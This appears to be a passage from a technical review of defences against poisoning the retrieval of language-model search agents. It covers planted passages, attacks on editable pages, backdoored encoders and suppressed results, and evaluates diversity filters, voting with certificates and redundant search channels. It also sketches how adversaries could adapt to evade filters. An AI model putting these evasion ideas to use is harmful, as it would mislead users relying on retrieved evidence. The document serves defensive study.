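| None | 97–98% | 0.64 | 0.01–0.02 | 67–203% |
| MMR | 27–29% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 85–139% |
| SMART | 23% | 0.35 | 0.36–0.37 | 68–105% |
| BRRA | 20% | 0.58 | 0.01–0.02 | 66–212% |
| BiasDef | 20% | 0.56 | 0.49 | 4–29% |

MMR greatly reduced the planted share of the results, but the answers still shifted from their normal position by about as much as a typical answer's distance from zero. One reason is that MMR applies no penalty to its first pick, so a planted passage that matches the question best always gets in. When the adversary planted only one passage, MMR increased the shifts for the two directions of attack from 67% and 92% with no defence to 89% and 124%. MMR had no block of planted passages to break up, and it had removed much of the legitimate evidence that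 would have diluted the planted one.

The loss of recall when there is no attack is a serious drawback for ordinary users. Good pages on the same question tend to resemble one another, so a rule that excludes similar pages discards some of them.

BRRA's reported figures are hard to reconcile, and one of them may be wrong. If planted passages made up only a fifth of those retrieved with the defence, the retrieved passages as a whole should have leaned less than they did without it, but they leaned just as far.

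An adversary could also adapt to MMR by making the planted passages differ more from one another, since MMR compares only embeddings. One passage could describe a patient, another a trial and a third a change in the law, all supporting the same side.

### BiasDef

BiasDef looks for a suspicious combination of relevance and one-sidedness. It works in five steps:

1. It retrieves more candidate passages than the model will read.
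2. It gives each candidate a polarization score, using the candidates themselves as the sample passages.
3. It splits the candidates at some level of similarity to the question, and chooses the level at which the scores above and below the split differ most.
4. It corrects the upper group, releasing passages whose scores resemble those of the lower group and adding lower passages whose embeddings lie close to the suspicious ones.
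5. It discards the suspicious group and fills the results from the rest.

The third step measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of passages above the split whose scores fall in interval $i$, and $Q(i)$ is the same share below it. The divergence is zero when the two groups have the same distribution of scores.

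Wu and Saxena prove that separating the planted passages from the legitimate ones gives a local maximum of this divergence, provided that every planted passage matches the question better and lies further towards one side than every legitimate one. In practice, only 75–78% of their planted passages were both unusually relevant and unusually one-sided, so the fourth step is necessary.

The paper reports that BiasDef reduced the bias in answers 8.8-fold compared with no defence and more than 6.2-fold compared with SMART. Both factors seem to come from averaging a separate ratio for each attack, which gives great weight to the one case where the shift fell to 4%. Averaging the shifts first gives 88% for SMART and 19% for BiasDef, a 4.6-fold reduction, which is still large. However, BiasDef filters passages by the same kind of score used to measure its success, so human readers might see a smaller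 difference.

With ten planted passages, BiasDef and SMART let in similar shares of them, but BiasDef's failures were concentrated in fewer questions. For over 70% of questions, it kept every planted passage out of the top five. Since planted passages took 14% of the places on average across all the attacks, they must have taken about half the places or more in the questions where it failed. Users would usually get a normal answer, but occasionally a heavily skewed one.

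The tests used the original attack, not one adapted to BiasDef, but they show how an adversary could begin to adapt it. With ten planted passages, 9–11% of those that were both highly relevant and strongly one-sided got past the filter, compared with 31–32% of the others. With only one planted passage, the rates were 26–29% for highly relevant, strongly one-sided passages and 86–93% for others. An adversary could therefore write fewer, milder passages, though each would have less influence. It could also plant enough passages to fill most of the candidate set, leaving BiasDef with few legitimate ones for comparison.

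### Looking for a common origin

MMR, SMART, BRRA and BiasDef all rely on passage content, so none of them would detect that the five pages about the water filter depend on one test. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier defence, by Zhou and colleagues, that merges pages sharing a writing template so that they count once. This defence reduced the influence of copied claims on research agents, but an adversary can use a language model to give each copy a different structure.

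*EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs that pages share an origin by comparing the reasons they give. When retrieved passages disagree about a fact, the system hides the disputed value and compares the surrounding accounts, including who acted, what happened, when, and how. If several passages give the same account in different words, the system counts their support as weak. It also checks whether each value fits the other retrieved facts.

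A disagreement can be innocent, as when a guideline recommended 50 mg of a drug in 2015 and a new one recommends 100 mg in 2026. The system therefore looks for a specific event that connects the old value to the new one. It then keeps both values as history, sets one aside as suspect, or flags the conflict to the model as unresolved.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with progressively more elaborate attacks. The table shows how often each system mistook a manipulated value for a genuine update:

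| What the adversary does | EvoTrustRAG | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the false claim | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Also invents a date or event | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Also adds supporting details | 12.1% | 24.7% |
| Also tailors the text to the retriever and the system's criteria | 16.0% | 31.2% |

Under the strongest attack, the adversary's answer still appeared in 23.1% of cases. The researchers constructed the conflicts, so the rates may differ for real disagreements on the web.

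A more basic limit, which Nie and colleagues acknowledge, is that the system needs at least one accurate passage to compare with the false ones. If planted pages have crowded out all the others and tell a consistent story, the agent finds no conflict to investigate. Methods that question the model about each document separately and take a vote also fail if copies of one false claim hold most of the votes.

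### When helpful evidence gets through

Requiring diverse sources assumes that the agent will use good evidence if some reaches the results. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues tested this assumption on health questions in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025). They took questions and documents from two public collections, where expert assessors had labelled the documents as helpful, harmful or neutral. They then added documents that a language model had written to seem credible but mislead the reader, for example by reversing a factual claim.

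The researchers varied which documents the model received, in what combinations and in what order. They also wrote a neutral version of each question, a version that presupposed the correct answer, and a version that presupposed the wrong one. For a treatment that doesn't work, the last version would ask why it works.

Misleading documents made the models' answers agree with the medical evidence much less often, but the models remained robust when helpful documents were also present. They resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that this may be due to safety training on COVID-19. If so, models may be less resistant to misinformation on subjects that their safety training didn't cover.

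The experiment supplied the documents directly, so it shows the benefit of having helpful evidence in the results but not how to retrieve it. It also kept the documents the same when the question changed. In a search agent, a question that presupposes the wrong answer can also change the queries, and therefore which documents are retrieved.

Truthful evidence doesn't always protect an agent from a false document. In *DRNOISE*, agents usually found some truthful evidence, but adding a document with a direct false answer lowered a GPT-5.4 agent's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%. The accuracy of a differently designed agent using the same model fell from 70.0% to 22.0%. The truthful evidence in that test was scattered across several records that the agent had to combine. With the false document present, agents made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and the share that found all the records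 they needed fell from 45% to 16%. Diverse results may protect an agent only if the truthful pages answer the question as directly as the false one does.

### Excluding pages that anyone can edit

A designer can also give up some diversity to use only sources that strangers can't change. Zhang and colleagues tested this against WARP, their attack that adds text to popular editable pages. They blocked the agent Co-STORM from using eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and reran their 176 questions.

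| | Normal | With the platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations per report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Report quality, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Variety among sources, by embedding | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Blocking stops any attack through those platforms. The paper's abstract states that blocking degrades the reports, but measured quality fell by only 0.04 points. Zhang and colleagues warn that the scores came from a language model and mainly reflect how well the agent writes, so they may miss the loss of first-hand experience. The agent didn't search more to replace the blocked pages. An adversary could still use a smaller forum that isn't blocked, or a compromised ordinary site.

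Filtering individual passages would preserve more sources, but the simple filters the researchers tried didn't work. One common filter removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability, because some attacks produce garbled passages. WARP's additions were slightly more predictable than ordinary posts, so this filter would tend to remove honest posts and keep planted ones. Having a language model check every retrieved page would increase model calls by 33–61%, or by 7–11% if it checked only pages from the eight platforms. The researchers calculated these increases but didn't test how accurate the checks would be.

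They also looked for signs of the attack in finished reports. Attacked reports had average similarities of 0.86 to 0.89 to unattacked reports on the same question, while unattacked reports on related questions had similarities of only 0.72 to 0.80 to one another. This comparison favours the attacked reports, because two reports on the same question will be more alike. A fairer test would have compared them with a second unattacked run. Still, adding one product to a long report changes little of it, so a check on the report's overall content would probably miss the addition.

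### Limits per publisher

A publisher quota allows each publisher at most $m$ of the $k$ results. An adversary with a single site could then take at most $m$ results, and would need at least $k/m$ sites to take all $k$. If the agent reads ten results and the limit is two, the adversary would need at least five sites.

No experiment covered here tests a requirement for diverse sources, but the work of Chen and colleagues suggests a weakness. Extra copies of one fake page didn't sway Gemini 3 Flash any further, but additional sources did, so the requirement would restrict the kind of repetition that persuaded this model least. It would be more useful against crowding out, because pages from one site could no longer fill all the search results.

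Requiring different types of source wouldn't have stopped Chen and colleagues' attack either, because its pages imitated different types, such as an institution, a news outlet and a forum, and all agreed with each other. Instructing the agent to examine its sources and check them against each other lowered the attack's success rates but didn't eliminate the problem.

New websites are cheap, and the Pravda network already has about 150. A quota could treat all sites with one owner as a single publisher, but owners can register sites under different names. Requiring a site to have existed for several years would make this harder for the adversary, but it would also exclude legitimate new sites and wouldn't affect WARP, which uses established pages.

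Quotas can also remove independent evidence. If a drug regulator has published five separate investigations of a drug, a limit of two per publisher would hide three of them. A Reddit discussion may contain reports from dozens of unconnected people, but Reddit counts as one publisher. In both cases there are more origins than publishers, whereas in the water-filter example there are fewer.

### False balance

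Requiring different viewpoints creates another problem when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side. Suppose 97 of 100 independent studies find a treatment safe and three find it harmful. If the agent receives five search results and a rule reserves one for an opposing study, 20% of the results will report harm, compared with 3% of the studies. Reserving two raises that to 40%. An agent that treats the results as a representative sample will greatly overestimate how much experts disagree.

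The rule also helps an adversary who can't outrank the mainstream evidence. When few genuine pages oppose a well-supported claim, a planted page only has to outrank those few to take the reserved place.

BiasDef could make a similar mistake even without a quota. On a settled question, the most relevant pages may all agree because the evidence is good, while less relevant pages vary more. BiasDef could then treat that agreement as a sign of manipulation and discard the best evidence.

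A designer can avoid some of this by applying the requirement to the agent's searches instead of its results. The agent would always search for opposing evidence, but it wouldn't have to include that evidence in the results or give it equal space in the answer. If it found three opposing studies and 97 supporting ones, it could report those numbers after checking that the studies were independent.

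## Do redundant evidence channels help?

A search agent has redundant evidence channels when it can reach the same evidence by routes that fail for different reasons. The routes might be two search engines, or a search engine and a curated database. If one route fails to return a document, the agent may still find it through another. Diversity rules can't recover a missing document because they choose only among those the agent has already retrieved.

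### Independent failures and shared ones

Suppose an agent looks for a hospital's report through three channels, and each channel misses it with probability 0.3. If the misses are independent, all three miss it with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$. Now add a 10% chance of a shared cause that hides the report from all three, for example because the hospital has taken the page offline. The probability of missing it becomes

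$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.027 = 0.124,$$

which is more than four times as high. Further channels hardly help:

| Channels | All miss, independent failures | All miss, with a 10% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.181 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.124 |
| 6 | 0.0007 | 0.101 |

Halving the shared cause to 5% brings the figure for three channels down to 0.076, which is better than doubling the number of channels.

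An adversary who wants to hide a document will look for a shared cause, so the 10% could be far too low for the documents that matter most. The agent's query is one such cause. If a planted page leads the agent to search for an invented name, the agent will send that name to all three engines.

### BRRA: many queries through one encoder

BRRA, one of the defences Wu and Saxena tested, repeats each search with random noise added to the query's embedding. This looks like redundancy, but every version of the query goes through the same encoder and searches the same corpus.

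With ten planted passages, the defended system found no more of the relevant pages than an undefended one, and its answers shifted about as much.

Noise changes the ranking little because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given passage. With 768 dimensions, a common size for such encoders, adding noise as long as the query vector typically changes a passage's score by only about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04. Passages with nearly equal scores may change places, but a planted passage with a clear lead keeps it. Wu and Saxena give a similar explanation and add that the noisy queries stay more than 0.9 similar to the original. At the noise level they state, the similarity should be closer to 0.71, although the ranking would still change little.

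If the ranking barely changes, BRRA's reported planted share of 20% is probably the wrong figure. A share close to the undefended 97–98% would fit the other results much better. The name is also confusing because Tran and colleagues describe BRRA as an attack that plants biased documents. The defence may be a countermeasure from the same work.

### A second retriever or a second engine

A channel that works differently can recover what the first one loses, but only if the fault lies in a part that the two don't share:

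| Second channel | What it still shares with the first | What it could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search beside embedding search | The corpus and the agent's query | Pages that a backdoored encoder ranks low, or whose embedding someone has shifted with a small edit |
| Another search engine | The web and the agent's query | Pages that the first engine suppressed or never indexed |
| A curated database or register | The agent's understanding of the question | Records that planted pages crowd out on the web |

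Many systems merge keyword and embedding scores into one ranked list. FORGE's planted documents got through this kind of merged ranking, but Pan and colleagues didn't compare it with either method alone, so their result shows only that merging didn't stop the attack. A page written for a particular query usually shares both its words and its meaning, so both methods rank it highly.

Separate lists are more useful than a merged list when one retriever is faulty. If each method fills five of the ten places, a page that ranks first by keywords reaches the agent however low the encoder ranks it. In a merged list, a very low rank from one method can push the page out. A large difference between the two lists on questions containing a particular word would also be a reason to suspect a backdoor.

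Search engines can differ in what they index, how they rank it and which websites admit their crawlers. But some search services license results from another company's index, so two brands may amount to one channel. Using more engines also won't help if the publisher has deleted the page.

### Answering from each document separately

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can affect how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which avoids this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combining the answers.

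For multiple-choice questions, the system counts votes. Free text is harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The model writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version builds the answer one token at a time, adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token after reading each passage. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

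The researchers tested this with ten Google results per question, one of them replaced by a planted passage. On short-answer questions about current affairs, Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, answered 16% correctly with no defence and 72% with the keyword version. Without an attack, the figures were 69% and 71%, so the defence did not reduce accuracy here.

These were questions a single passage could answer. But if an agent has to find out whether Instagram's parent company has more employees than Google, each passage may contain only one of the numbers, and a model that reads the passages separately will keep replying that it doesn't know. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and voting on each. They can also group several passages and take one answer per group, but one planted passage then spoils the whole group's vote.

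### A certificate in numbers

Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Xiang and colleagues therefore calculate a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. Let $k$ be the number of passages and $k'$ the most an adversary can plant. Planted passages push out the lowest-ranked ones, so the top $k - k'$ legitimate passages remain whatever the adversary writes. If one answer leads by more than $k'$ votes among these, the planted passages can't overturn it.

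Take the question of whether the invented supplement Zelvane can injure the liver, with ten passages and at most two planted ones:

| Passages | Yes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| The top eight, which the adversary can't push out | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Among the top eight, "yes" leads by three votes, which is more than two, so the certificate holds. If the adversary plants two passages that answer "no", "yes" still wins five votes to four.

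The researchers report the share of questions for which such a guarantee holds and the guaranteed answer is correct. With one planted passage out of ten, the share was 71% for multiple-choice questions with Mistral-7B, and 38% for short-answer questions with the keyword version. The 38% holds against every possible planted passage, whereas the 72% above is how often the defence worked against one attack. The guaranteed share fell to zero when the adversary could plant five of the ten passages.

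### Why the certificate doesn't cover removal

Now suppose that the operator of a search engine suppresses four of the six passages that answer "yes", and that the four passages that replace them don't address the question. "No" wins by three votes to two. The operator has planted nothing, so it has stayed within every limit on planted passages. The certificate can only protect the vote among the passages that the engine returned, and the operator changed that vote by choosing those passages.

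If the operator suppresses all six, "no" wins three to zero. The wrong answer would pass the test for two planted passages, since its lead is three. To someone who doesn't know the right answer, this result would look more secure than the honest vote with two planted passages, which "yes" won by only one.

RobustRAG also has a certificate for an adversary who can replace up to $k'$ passages anywhere in the list. Each replacement can take one vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up, so the lead among all ten passages must exceed $2k'$. In the example, a lead of three is enough to withstand one replacement but not two. The certificate therefore covers removal, but only of up to $k'$ passages, which is one in the example, and a search engine or backdoored retriever that hides documents can hide more than that.

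Planted passages also break the limit when they crowd out other passages. In experiments by Zou and colleagues and by Wu and Saxena, planted passages took almost all of the top five places. In their survey, Xu and colleagues observe that defences of this kind often assume malicious passages are a bounded minority, and that few defences of any kind have been tested against attackers who know how they work. RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, is one of the exceptions. They accept that robustness is impossible once malicious passages outnumber useful ones, and argue that a person relying on the same passages would also fail.

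### Later methods

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to lose less information than a vote on keywords. It also answers from each document separately, but then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the main model answers from those documents together. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents.

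The paper's proof assumes that the adversary controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction checker is accurate. With ten documents, two of them corrupted, the checker must wrongly flag fewer than about 6% of pairs of legitimate answers as contradictory, and this limit gets stricter as the number of documents grows. The paper's checker is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Its error rate on real search answers may be lower, but the published figures don't establish that it is accurate enough for the proof to apply.

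The two teams disagree about whether to trust a document's rank. Shen and colleagues argue that search companies have spent more than two decades making high ranks hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues don't treat rank as a sign of reliability because attackers can influence it. The WARP attack supports their caution, since it adds text to pages that already rank well.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid generating an answer for every document. Their system forms all possible subsets of $n$ texts from the $K$ it retrieved and compares the subsets' embeddings. It looks for the subset at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of them, and gives the model a weighted average of that subset's embeddings. With $\varepsilon$ planted texts, the method needs more than half of the subsets to be free of them:

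$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

Ten texts form 120 possible subsets of three. One planted text leaves 84 of these clean, but two leave only 56, which is less than half and therefore too few. With subsets of two, the method would still work with two planted texts, because 28 of the 45 subsets would be clean.

Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on MS MARCO when 20% of the retrieved texts were planted. Their certificate limits how far the combined embedding can move, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. "Safe for the liver" and "unsafe for the liver" can have similar embeddings, so the answer could reverse even if the embedding moves only slightly.

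Neither method helps when honest documents are in the minority. If an adversary has suppressed most of the evidence of harm and only two reports of it remain, those reports will contradict everything else, and a system that keeps the largest consistent set of documents will discard them as well.

### Searching for both sides

Two agents could also search for evidence supporting opposite conclusions while a third model compares what they find. The theory of competing parties suggests that this can protect a reader if each side can find and deliver its evidence. The second agent writes different queries, so it could correct a search that a planted page has steered towards one side. But if both agents use the same search engine, suppressed documents stay hidden from both.

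In the closest experiment, by Zhu and colleagues, a second agent checked the first agent's research. This helped somewhat, even though both agents searched the same contaminated collection. An experiment that varied the search engine and the direction of the search separately would show which matters more.

When the opposing search finds nothing, the agent has to decide how strongly that suggests no contrary study exists. Suppose it starts with an even chance that one exists, and that one channel would find an existing study 70% of the time. After one empty search, the chance that a study exists falls to 23%. After empty searches on three independent channels it falls to 2.6%, but with the 10% shared cause it falls only to 11%. An agent that treats three related channels as independent will therefore be too confident that no contrary study exists.

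### Proving that a database returned everything

For some databases, a user can check that a server has left nothing out. Suppose a public register sorts its records of clinical trials by drug name. The register's owner computes a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if the record does. The owner then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the owner publishes the final value, called its root.

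1. An agent asks a server that it doesn't trust for every trial of Zelvane.
2. The server returns the matching records, the record just before them and the record just after them, along with the hashes that connect all of these to the root.
3. The agent recomputes the root and compares it with the published one.
4. If they match, the positions in the tree show that the records are consecutive, so no trial of Zelvane is missing between them.

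For a million records, connecting one record to the root takes about 20 hashes. The proof covers only the register as published, so an owner who left a trial out before computing the root could still prove that the search results were complete. Rules that require researchers to register a trial before they know its results make such omissions harder.

Ranked similarity search has no such order to rely on. To prove that ten passages are the most similar to a query, the server has to show that every other passage in the corpus scored lower. With a small corpus, the user can repeat the calculation. The embeddings of 100,195 pages, at 768 numbers each, take up about 300 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can compare a query with all of them. For an index of the web, the user would need a cryptographic proof of the whole search, which would take a lot of computation to produce. Large systems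 also tend to use approximate search, which saves time by skipping most of the corpus, so they can miss a relevant passage even when working as designed.

Even a perfect proof would not stop many of the attacks. If ten planted pages match the query better than the hospital's report does, the correct top ten omits the report. If the encoder has a backdoor, the proof shows only that the server ran the backdoored encoder correctly. The survey by Xu and colleagues includes a system called Proof-Carrying Answers, which attaches cryptographic provenance to the path from evidence to answer. This provenance shows where the evidence came from, but not what else the corpus contained.

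### Cost, and what to do when channels disagree

With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It made ten model calls, but each covered only one passage, so the slowdown was less than tenfold. ReliabilityRAG also compares every pair of answers, which means 45 comparisons for ten documents and 190 for twenty. A search agent would have to repeat this work in each round. Using three engines triples the number of search requests, and the agent also has to read the additional pages. The agent could save money by exploring with one channel and using the others only for the claims its answer depends on, but this would leave the exploration open to steering.

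More channels also give planted pages more ways in. Suppose each of three independent channels returns a genuine report with probability 0.7 and a planted page with probability 0.3. The agent could read every page that any channel returns, or require agreement:

| The agent reads a page if | It misses the genuine report | It reads the planted page |
|---|---|---|
| At least one channel returns it | 2.7% | 65.7% |
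| At least two return it | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| All three return it | 65.7% | 2.7% |

A planted page that closely matches the query would probably do better than this on every channel, so requiring the channels to agree would stop fewer planted pages than the table suggests.

For withheld evidence, the agent should use the first rule to decide what to read. If only one of three engines returns a page, the other two engines' omissions give no evidence about its content, so the agent shouldn't count them as votes against it. If engine A omits the hospital's case reports on Zelvane and engine B returns them, the agent should open the reports and judge them by their origin and methods. It can be stricter about what it believes and require independent support before repeating a claim as fact.

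Disagreement between engines is weak evidence that one is withholding a page, since engines often return different pages for ordinary reasons. The agent can learn more by searching engine A for the exact title of the missing report. If the report appears, engine A has indexed it but ranked it too low for the original query. If it doesn't appear, engine A may never have indexed it or may have removed it. In that case, the agent should say in its answer that it found the report through only one of its channels.
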